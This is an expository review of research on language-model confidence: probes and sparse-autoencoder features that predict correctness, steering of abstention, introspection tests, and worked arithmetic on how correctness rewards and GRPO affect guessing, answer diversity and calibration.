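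Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before and after attempting problems in factual recall, logic and mathematics. The later estimates were usually better, most clearly for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, where average ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Five smaller open models improved much less on mathematics, with AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.62.

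In most layers of the open models, probes on the activations were also better calibrated after a solution than before it. Kale then trained a predictor to estimate the later probe's outputs from the activations before the solution. This predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration, which suggests that some of the information was available before the model began its solution.

How much reasoning adds may depend on the task. When Sarfati and colleagues made a forecasting model answer immediately, its answer and confidence were mostly the same as after a full chain of reasoning. The prompt already included news articles with evidence for the forecast, whereas a model has to work out most of what it needs for a mathematics problem. A study that finds a weak signal before the answer may therefore have measured it too early.

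### What else a probe could be detecting

Anything that makes questions easier or harder can help a probe predict correctness. The 2026 study *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* looks at whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted success better than chance, so the researchers also fitted probes to activations after subtracting the part that prompt length could explain.

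*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes of the model's activations with classifiers that use only features of the prompt, including the category of question. Using activations improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The gain was larger, at 7.4 points, for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. That difference makes sense because the model's activations determine whether it refuses, but whether an answer is true also depends on the world.

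The wording of an answer can also indicate whether it is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The researchers then designed a task in which the text offered no clues. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge a proposed final position. On short paths, where the model could do some of the calculation, a probe scored 0.70 and a measure taken from the model's output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe's lead shrank to 0.58 against 0.54.

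Researchers can also compare a probe with a control probe trained on shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for activations taken from different points in a chain of reasoning. Some points led to success more often than others, so a probe could have done well just by detecting the position. Shuffling the labels only among activations from the same position left the control probes with nothing but position to learn from. The real probes beat them by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

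Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the probe's AUROC within a question was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer. The probe therefore mostly detected which questions the model could answer, and was much worse at detecting which of the model's answers to the same question was right.

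*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Across questions, activations from early in the reasoning predicted whether an answer was correct little better than question difficulty alone, but they could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. A signal about the question may be enough for deciding when to say "I don't know", but catching a particular mistake requires a signal about the answer.

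### Features for names the model recognizes

A probe can show that a model's activations predict correctness without showing what those activations represent. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

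Some features in the middle layers were active almost exclusively for known names, and others almost exclusively for unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four subjects. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues then artificially strengthened these features, a method known as steering. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player. When the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" feature, refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than the steering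 results that the model normally uses the feature, because the steering vectors were very large, about twice the size of the activations they changed. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

These features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, before it had learned to refuse. Chat training seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to refusal. Later training could presumably weaken that connection without removing the signal.

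Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a related mechanism in which refusal is the default. Features that promote a "can't answer" response are active for almost any user question. When the subject is familiar, "known answer" features suppress them and the model answers. For example, it answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it can't find a record of Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Artificially activating the "known answer" features makes it name an apparently random sport for Batkin.

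The same mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't available. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The Israeli students who felt they could recognize which state contains Yale made a similar mistake. This account of the circuit is incomplete. The interventions had to be strong, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

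Recognizing a name is also different from being unsure of a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732, among the questions the model answered. In ordinary text, the feature was active in passages about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

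### Accuracy and consistency as cues

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated which cues models learn to use to predict their own accuracy. Using multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, they trained ten open models to predict the probability that the original version of each model assigned to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, the predictions of a probe trained together with each model had a correlation of 0.73 with it on question categories left out of training.

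For each question, Yax and colleagues also measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

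On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model predicted high accuracy for many medical questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer. Across all ten models, predictions followed accuracy more closely on questions near the training data and consistency more closely on distant ones.

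Yax and colleagues suggest that on inputs similar to the training data, a model learns how well it does on particular topics, much as an outside observer could, and that on other inputs it relies on how concentrated its own beliefs are. The predictions still followed consistency when the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network, so the probe wasn't simply reading the final output.

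Neither cue directly shows whether an answer is correct. Consistency resembles the ease with which one answer comes to mind, which can also mislead people. It differs from the cue in Koriat's accessibility account, which is the amount of information that comes to mind. Several competing answers would strengthen a person's feeling of knowing on that account but lower a language model's consistency. A model's learned sense of how well it does on a topic is closer to familiarity, because it depends on the kind of question rather than the particular answer.

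The models in this experiment answered without reasoning first, and the training left them unable to answer questions at all, so the results are a limited guide to ordinary models. The experiment shows which cues these models can learn to use, but other models may rely on different ones. Still, if a model's signal depends mainly on how consistent its answers are, training that makes wrong answers more consistent would make the signal less informative, even if the model still detected consistency perfectly.

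### From confidence to the decision to answer

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe might recover the length of a prompt from the activations even if length has no effect on whether the model answers. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to answer. They gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each and calculated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the options. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions much better than the difficulty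 or content of the questions did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, which corresponds to its threshold for answering.

The researchers ran the causal test on Gemma 3 27B. From questions the model had answered correctly, they selected 25 on which it was much more confident in its answer than in abstaining, and 25 on which the difference was small. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the steering direction. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. Strong steering towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%, and strong steering towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

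A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model converted confidence into a decision. This separation isn't perfect. The researchers chose the original questions partly by the model's confidence in abstaining, so the direction may represent willingness to answer as well as confidence that an answer is right.

The models could also adjust their decisions to instructions. When told to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

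The confidence that controlled these decisions was often a poor guide to correctness. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 from the option probabilities. After the researchers controlled for those probabilities and the model's stated confidence, the remaining information about correctness in the activations predicted abstention only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.51). The questions may partly explain the weak result, since they came from SimpleQA, and Ministral's probe also performed poorly on a version of that set.

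Abstaining also improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it answered when it could abstain, even though it skipped more than half. Koriat and Goldsmith's participants likewise gained little from abstaining when the questions were deceptive.

### Whether models can report their internal states

A model might use a confidence signal to decide whether to answer, yet be unable to report on that signal. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show that models can report their internal states.

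In one kind of experiment, researchers calculate labels from a model's activations and ask the model to predict them from a few examples. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict these labels from the input alone. One set of labels described how strongly Gemma 3 27B held to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it. The model predicted 48% of these labels correctly, while a classifier that saw only the names in the question and the false answer predicted 57%. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama models did little better than if they had always chosen the most common label.

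In the other kind of experiment, researchers add a concept to a model's activations and test whether it can detect the change. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported tampering on these trials too. They seem to have detected something unusual without being able to tell whether the cause was in their activations or the prompt.

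Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to use information that isn't available from the input and to represent its internal states as its own. A rule that prints a warning whenever activations become unusually large could detect tampering without representing the model's states this way. Their experiments didn't test reports about whether an answer is correct, and so don't rule out a useful confidence signal. Stated confidence could be reliable without this kind of introspection, as long as the number the model writes depends on a signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't.

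## What a reward for correct answers pays for

The probes and features described so far came mostly from finished models. The effect of reward training on those signals depends on which behaviors change the reward, and we can work out much of that with simple arithmetic.

### The incentive to guess

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability p of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, answering earns

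p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more whenever p is above 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with about 1 chance in 365, beats abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove the general version: whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading. Their subject was benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The arithmetic is the same when the score is a training reward.

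To maximize this reward, a model still needs enough self-knowledge to pick the candidate answer most likely to be right. But it doesn't need to know how likely that is, since it should give its best candidate whether the chance of being right is 90% or 5%. Deciding when to say "I don't know" requires a comparison between questions, the task that the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* did best. Making that comparison doesn't directly increase a correctness reward. It may do so indirectly, if a model that detects its own uncertainty checks its work and gets more answers right.

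GRPO applies the incentive to guess unevenly. Suppose that in the earlier group of 16 attempts with four correct, three of the other twelve said "I don't know". The update treats those three exactly like wrong answers, and guessing is reinforced only because some guesses were right. If no attempt is right, the reward has no effect, so it doesn't discourage abstaining. When each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a group of 16 contains a correct one only about 28% of the time. If a model stops abstaining on questions far beyond its ability, where abstaining would be most useful, it would therefore have learned this mainly by generalizing from easier questions.

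### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. Answering then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average. This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula), and 0.9 requires 9. The same formula gives the thresholds mentioned earlier for the scoring rules of Ghosh and colleagues and of Koriat and Goldsmith.

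Chow derived this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. According to *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, a system in Chow's model should abstain when the expected penalty for classifying exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for abstaining, the system should abstain when 1 − p > d. Setting d to 1 − t gives the threshold above. Plain correctness scoring penalizes abstaining as much as an error, so d is 1 and the system never gains by abstaining.

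Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state its threshold, because no single model can be best for every penalty if it isn't told which one applies. Varying the stated threshold has a further advantage in training. A model trained with one unstated penalty could learn a single fixed criterion for answering, but a threshold that changes from question to question forces the model to compare its confidence with a number. The reward would then depend on how likely the answer is to be right, as well as on which answer is most likely.

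### Why the answers become more alike

A model's average reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all responses, where π(y) is the probability of response y and R(y) is its reward. If correct responses earn 1 and all others earn 0, this sum is the total probability of a correct response. A model can bring it to 1 by spreading its probability over many correct responses or by putting all of it on one, so the objective doesn't reward keeping more than one correct response likely.

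The learning process can also remove less common correct responses. Suppose that one correct response has a probability of 40%, another has 20%, and wrong responses make up the rest. If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.6. In the simplest kind of update, the score that the model converts into a response's probability changes in proportion to that probability × (the response's reward − the average reward). This gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the more common correct response and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the other, so the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes this collapse onto fewer responses to the goal of maximizing average reward, rather than to a fault in a particular algorithm.

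If a question has one right answer, developers want the model to concentrate on it. The trouble comes with questions that the model can't tell apart. Imagine many questions that look alike to the model, where A is right for 60% of them and B for the other 40%. If the model answers A with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q = 1. The best policy is to answer A every time. Repeated samples would then agree perfectly, although 40% of the answers would be wrong.

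Next-token prediction has a different optimum, q = 0.6, because it maximizes the average log-probability of the true continuation, here 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q). Kalai and colleagues use a more general form of this argument to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. If rescaling a model's probabilities would improve its predictions, ordinary training should already have rescaled them. Base training therefore encourages the spread of answers to match the model's accuracy, which a correctness reward discourages.

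### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The drift penalty described earlier, which many versions of RLVR include, works against this concentration. It usually measures drift from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The training objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

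where π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight on the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best solution. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each correct response by exp(1/β), then scales all the probabilities down by the same factor so that they add up to 1. A correct response that started out twice as likely as another correct response stays twice as likely, so the ideal solution preserves variety among correct responses.

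With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², or about 7.39. A correct answer that starts at 60% ends at

(0.6 × 7.39) / (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4) = 4.43 / 4.83 ≈ 0.92

With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, a correct answer that starts at 60% would end above 99.99%. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which strengthens the push toward correct answers. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives a formula for the chance of success after each round of GRPO with this penalty. For a correct answer at 60% and β = 0.5, it gives about 99% after one round. The formula leaves out the cap on changes in probability and assumes that the model can take on any distribution, so real training will be slower.

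Suppose, as an illustration, that the model has learned to favor whatever it already favors, and that the same sharpening carries over to a new question, where a wrong answer starts at 60% and the right one at 40%. The wrong answer would then rise to 92%. It would appear in about nine of ten samples instead of six, and anyone using agreement among samples as a measure of confidence would be badly misled. This outcome depends on an assumption about how the network generalizes, and the formula itself doesn't predict it. If the question had been part of the training, the right answer would have risen from 40% to about 83%.

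There is some evidence for that assumption. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model of 7 billion on mathematics problems. They compared the number of different answers that appeared during training with the number in an equally large set of samples from the starting model. Training produced fewer different answers even to problems the model had never solved, which gave it no reward to learn from. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that after long training, models could no longer solve some problems that the starting model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, though they could also solve some new ones. Neither result shows how much the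 probability of a wrong favorite answer rises, so the 92% remains hypothetical.

Sharpening of this kind doesn't by itself destroy discrimination. A favorite answer that starts at 90% would rise to 98.5%, which is still above 92%. But the difference becomes harder to see in a few samples:

| Starting probability of the favorite | After sharpening | Chance that ten samples all give the favorite, before | After |
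|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.5% | 35% | 86% |
| 60% | 92% | 0.6% | 42% |

Before training, ten identical answers would be strong evidence that the model heavily favored that answer. After training, they would be common whether or not the model had heavily favored that answer before training, and a researcher would need many more samples, or the token probabilities, to tell the two cases apart.

### Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward

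*Reaching Beyond the Mode* gives a formula for the correctness reward that depends only on the model's answer and the reference answer. "Canberra, 95% sure" and "Canberra, 55% sure" therefore get the same reward, and so do two wrong answers with those confidences. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add a Brier score so that the reward also depends on the model's stated confidence.

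Without such a term, two responses that differ only in their stated confidence have the same reward, so at the penalized optimum their relative probabilities are the same as in the starting model. Removing the KL penalty gives a similar result on average, provided the model states its confidence after its answer. The update strengthens each confidence statement that follows a right answer in proportion to how often the model already makes it, so no statement becomes more likely relative to the others. Expressions of doubt before the answer can change the answer, so a phrase like "Let me check that" may become more common if checking leads to more correct results.

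This calculation doesn't predict overconfidence on the training questions. Suppose a model states 80% confidence after right answers and 40% after wrong ones, and training raises its accuracy from 60% to 92% without changing those numbers. Its average confidence rises from 64% to about 77%, so it goes from 4 points overconfident to about 15 points underconfident, much like the people who practiced word pairs. In a real network, the stated confidence might change too, because the same weights produce the answers and the confidence statements. Learning to commit to answers could make those statements firmer, but that would be a side effect of the reward.

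### Pressure and neglect

A reward for correct answers directly trains a model to answer more often and to vary its answers less, because this more confident behavior earns more reward. The reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so stated confidence changes only as a side effect.

Training can push a model to answer without removing its internal signal of what it knows. It only has to reduce the signal's effect on behavior, for example by weakening the link between refusal and features like Gemma 2's "unknown" features. A frozen probe might then read the signal as well as before, and a penalty for errors might bring abstention back.

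Training that narrows the spread of a model's answers is a greater threat to the signal. If wrong answers become as consistent as right ones, the consistency cue that Yax and colleagues studied no longer helps tell them apart, and refitting a probe won't restore that information. A signal based on something else, such as familiarity with the topic, could survive.

If the reward simply neglects the model's sense of what it knows, the changes should be less orderly. Training changes the activations for other reasons, so a probe fitted before training may fail while one refitted afterward still works. Stated confidence may not keep up with changes in accuracy, leaving it too high or too low. Over a long training run, the internal signal could also decay if the model doesn't use it to get answers right, since nothing else in the reward would maintain it.

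The two explanations imply different patterns across experiments. If pressure on answers is the cause, most models should change in the same direction, and the effect should grow with training for as long as the model still gets mixed results. If neglect is the cause, the changes should vary in size and direction between models and tasks. A consistent rise in stated confidence would therefore be hard to explain by neglect alone, and would make a side effect of the pressure on answers more likely.

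### How GRPO can distort probability forecasts

The training algorithm can also push a model towards overconfidence, even when the reward favors accurate probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast yes-or-no events whose outcomes are partly random. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the forecast equals the true probability, so any lasting bias must come from another part of the training.

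They compared four ways of calculating the advantage of an attempt:

| Method | Advantage |
|---|---|
| PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) | reward minus an expected reward predicted by a separately trained model |
| RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) | reward minus the average of the other attempts |
| GRPO | reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation |
| GRPO without division | reward minus the group average |

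The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of "yes". A table of adjustable numbers stood in for the language model and produced one forecast, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. After training with standard GRPO, the forecast was 0.99 for every category whose true probability was above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. The other three methods gave forecasts close to the true probabilities.

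In the second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B on results from real cell biology. The model had to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity, and they tested it on genes it hadn't seen altered in training.

| Method | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
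| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

AUROC here measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above events that didn't. It fell on the artificial data because GRPO gave the same forecast to categories with quite different probabilities. Accuracy, counting any forecast above 50% as a "yes", was almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the gene experiment, GRPO's score on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late stage as the others, so its result may be worse than what a careful developer would release.

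The bias arises because the division shrinks large penalties. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a model considers raising its forecast from 0.70 to 0.75. The reward goes up by 0.069 if the event happens and down by 0.182 if it doesn't. On average the change is

0.7 × 0.069 − 0.3 × 0.182 ≈ −0.006

so the model should stay at 0.70. But all attempts in a group forecast the same event, and their rewards are more spread out when it doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore reduces the loss more than the gain. If it made both equal to 1, the average would be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the update would favor the higher forecast. As forecasts move towards 1, the spread of rewards after a non-event grows further, which makes the penalty for overconfidence count for even less.

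Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended this analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. They show that, for large groups, dividing by the standard deviation moves the target of training from the true probability of each outcome, q(k), to a value proportional to

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

where σ(k) is the spread of rewards when outcome k happens and ε is a small constant. The target stays correct only if the spread is the same for every outcome. Take three outcomes with true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and ignore ε. If the rewards are half as spread out for the first outcome as for the others, the target becomes 67%, 20% and 13%, which is overconfident. If they are twice as spread out, it becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, which is flatter and has a different favorite. The division can therefore cause overconfidence, underconfidence or a shift between outcomes.

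In practice, Ye and colleagues found overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast world events, with and without the division. Under a Brier-score reward, the final Brier score on test events was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, where lower is better. Under a logarithmic reward, the scores were 0.779 and 0.687. Part of the first difference came from forecasts in an invalid format, but leaving out the division still gave better scores when they compared only valid forecasts. The division mainly harmed calibration and had less effect on the model's ability to separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

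These experiments rewarded a reported probability, which ordinary RLVR doesn't do. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with plain correctness rewards, GRPO maximizes something close to the average of arcsin(√p) over questions, instead of the average of p, the chance of a correct answer. Since arcsin(√p) rises with p, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards changes how much each question counts but doesn't make the reward depend on stated confidence. The division therefore can't directly explain why a model trained only on correctness says "95% sure" too often. But it could undermine an attempt to correct this overconfidence by using GRPO to reward honest confidence. The bias might take a different form there, because some attempts at a question are right and others wrong, whereas all the forecasts in each of Bereket and Leskovec's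 groups shared a single outcome.

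## Agreement between answers and token probabilities before and after training

If correctness rewards make a model's answers more alike, researchers should be able to see the change by asking the same question many times. They can use agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. This method needs no probe and works on base models that respond poorly when asked how sure they are. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why base models should be well calibrated by this measure and test when they are.

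### Grouping answers by meaning

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning, so the probability of any one string understates how strongly a model favors Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. For most mathematics answers, they extracted the final number or expression. For factual questions, a second language model shortened each answer and judged which ones agreed.

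The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Lyon and 5 mean Marseille, the model is 70% confident in Paris. A calibrated model's most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

Agreement, like the consistency that Yax and colleagues measured, shows how strongly a model favors an answer, not whether the answer is correct. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction but reports that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset.

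### Why next-token training should calibrate agreement

Next-token training doesn't group answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious why the size of the largest group should match the model's accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a three-step explanation but fully prove only the first step.

They begin by showing that miscalibration leaves room for a simple improvement. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower the probability of every string in its favored group until they add up to 60%, and scale up the rest. The average log-probability of the true answer would then change by

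0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ +0.023

which is an improvement. If the model had been right 70% of the time, no such adjustment would have helped. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence level would improve its predictions.

The second step is to assume that base training has already made any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Existing proofs support only weaker versions of this assumption. Kalai and colleagues' argument about base models, described earlier, has the same form as this one.

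The remaining step concerns when the adjustment is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start favoring or avoiding Paris from its first token. To do this exactly, it would multiply the probability of each possible next token by

1 + (m − 1) × g

and then rescale. Here m is the factor applied to the favored group, and g is the chance that the finished answer will belong to that group if this token comes next. Going from 70% to 60% requires m ≈ 0.64. A first token that guarantees a Paris answer is multiplied by 0.64, one that rules Paris out by 1, and one that leaves the chances even by 0.82. The calculation is simple if the model can already estimate g. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could then carry it out, though not that training would find it.

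The model therefore has to predict its answer before it starts writing. This resembles the feeling of knowing that people have before they retrieve an answer, except that the model only has to predict the answer it will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models. Given only a grade-school mathematics problem, the add-on had to predict the distribution of answers the model would give. The researchers repeated this for brief answers, full sentences and worked solutions, making 15 combinations of model and answer format. The models' calibration was worst where the add-on predicted their answers badly, mainly for worked solutions. The researchers trained the add-ons only on the models' own answers, so they could predict poor calibration without knowing which answers were correct.

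### Base models, preference tuning and GPT-4

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets (GSM8K and a harder one) and two factual sets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), and every prompt included five worked examples of the required format. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. A weak model can be calibrated because its answers tend to vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly and doesn't know the answer.

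Models with further training for instructions or chat were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning, but its closest comparison tests Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without checking whether either is correct. The comparison covers Mistral 7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and that version after DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO model was much worse. This is good evidence that preference tuning harms calibration, but it doesn't show how rewarding correct answers would affect it.

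The best-known comparison of this kind, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), has the same limitation. The report plots accuracy against the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The probabilities matched accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterward. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward depends on human judgments of the answers, and gave few other details. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so a large change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the result.

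Both comparisons measure calibration and not discrimination, so they can't show whether the trained models' confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones.

### Reasoning aloud makes base models underconfident

Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, so their calibration got worse even without further training. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 worked solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach different wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. If this happened on every problem, accuracy would be 100%, confidence would be 60%, and the ECE would be 0.40.

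Part of this gap comes from grading the most common answer instead of each answer separately. In the example, 60% is exactly the chance that a single solution is right. Voting makes the final answer more accurate than a typical solution, but the share of solutions that agree on it doesn't reflect that gain.

Comparing a base model that answers directly with a reward-trained model that reasons therefore mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of reasoning. Having both models reason would isolate the effect of the reward. Sharpening could then even improve calibration. If training raised the share of right answers in the example from 60% to 92%, the ECE would fall from 0.40 to 0.08. On harder problems, where the most common answer is often wrong, the same sharpening would produce overconfidence.

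The instruction-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder mathematics set. This fits the sharpening account, but the models had been through several kinds of training, so the result can't be attributed to rewards.

### How much variety the reward stage removes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) separates the stages better. It measures how much the meanings of a model's outputs vary on tasks such as summarization, coding and creative writing. Two versions of the model, Think and Instruct, went through the same three training stages, the last using the same RLVR method. Think had lost most of its variety before RLVR, which restored about 5% of the loss. Instruct still had some variety left, and RLVR reduced it further. A third version, RL-Zero, was trained with rewards directly from the base model and kept a median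 of 94% of the base model's variety.

Earlier stages therefore seem to account for most of the loss in this family, much as imitation rather than rewards accounted for the drop in abstentions that Zeng and colleagues found. But variety in summaries and stories differs from disagreement about an answer, since a model could keep many ways of explaining a solution while its final answers converged.

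Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Before training, the model's correct solutions had a higher average log-probability per token than its wrong ones. After training, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller.

They also changed how strongly training favored varied output by adding a multiple of the model's entropy to the objective. Penalizing entropy made the overconfidence worse and the gap smaller, while rewarding it reduced both effects, and the larger of two bonuses helped more. This makes it more likely that the loss of variety itself contributes to the problem. Learning doesn't seem to require that loss, because when the researchers adjusted the bonus to keep entropy near its starting level, the model was more accurate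 on the 2024 AIME than the one trained without a bonus.

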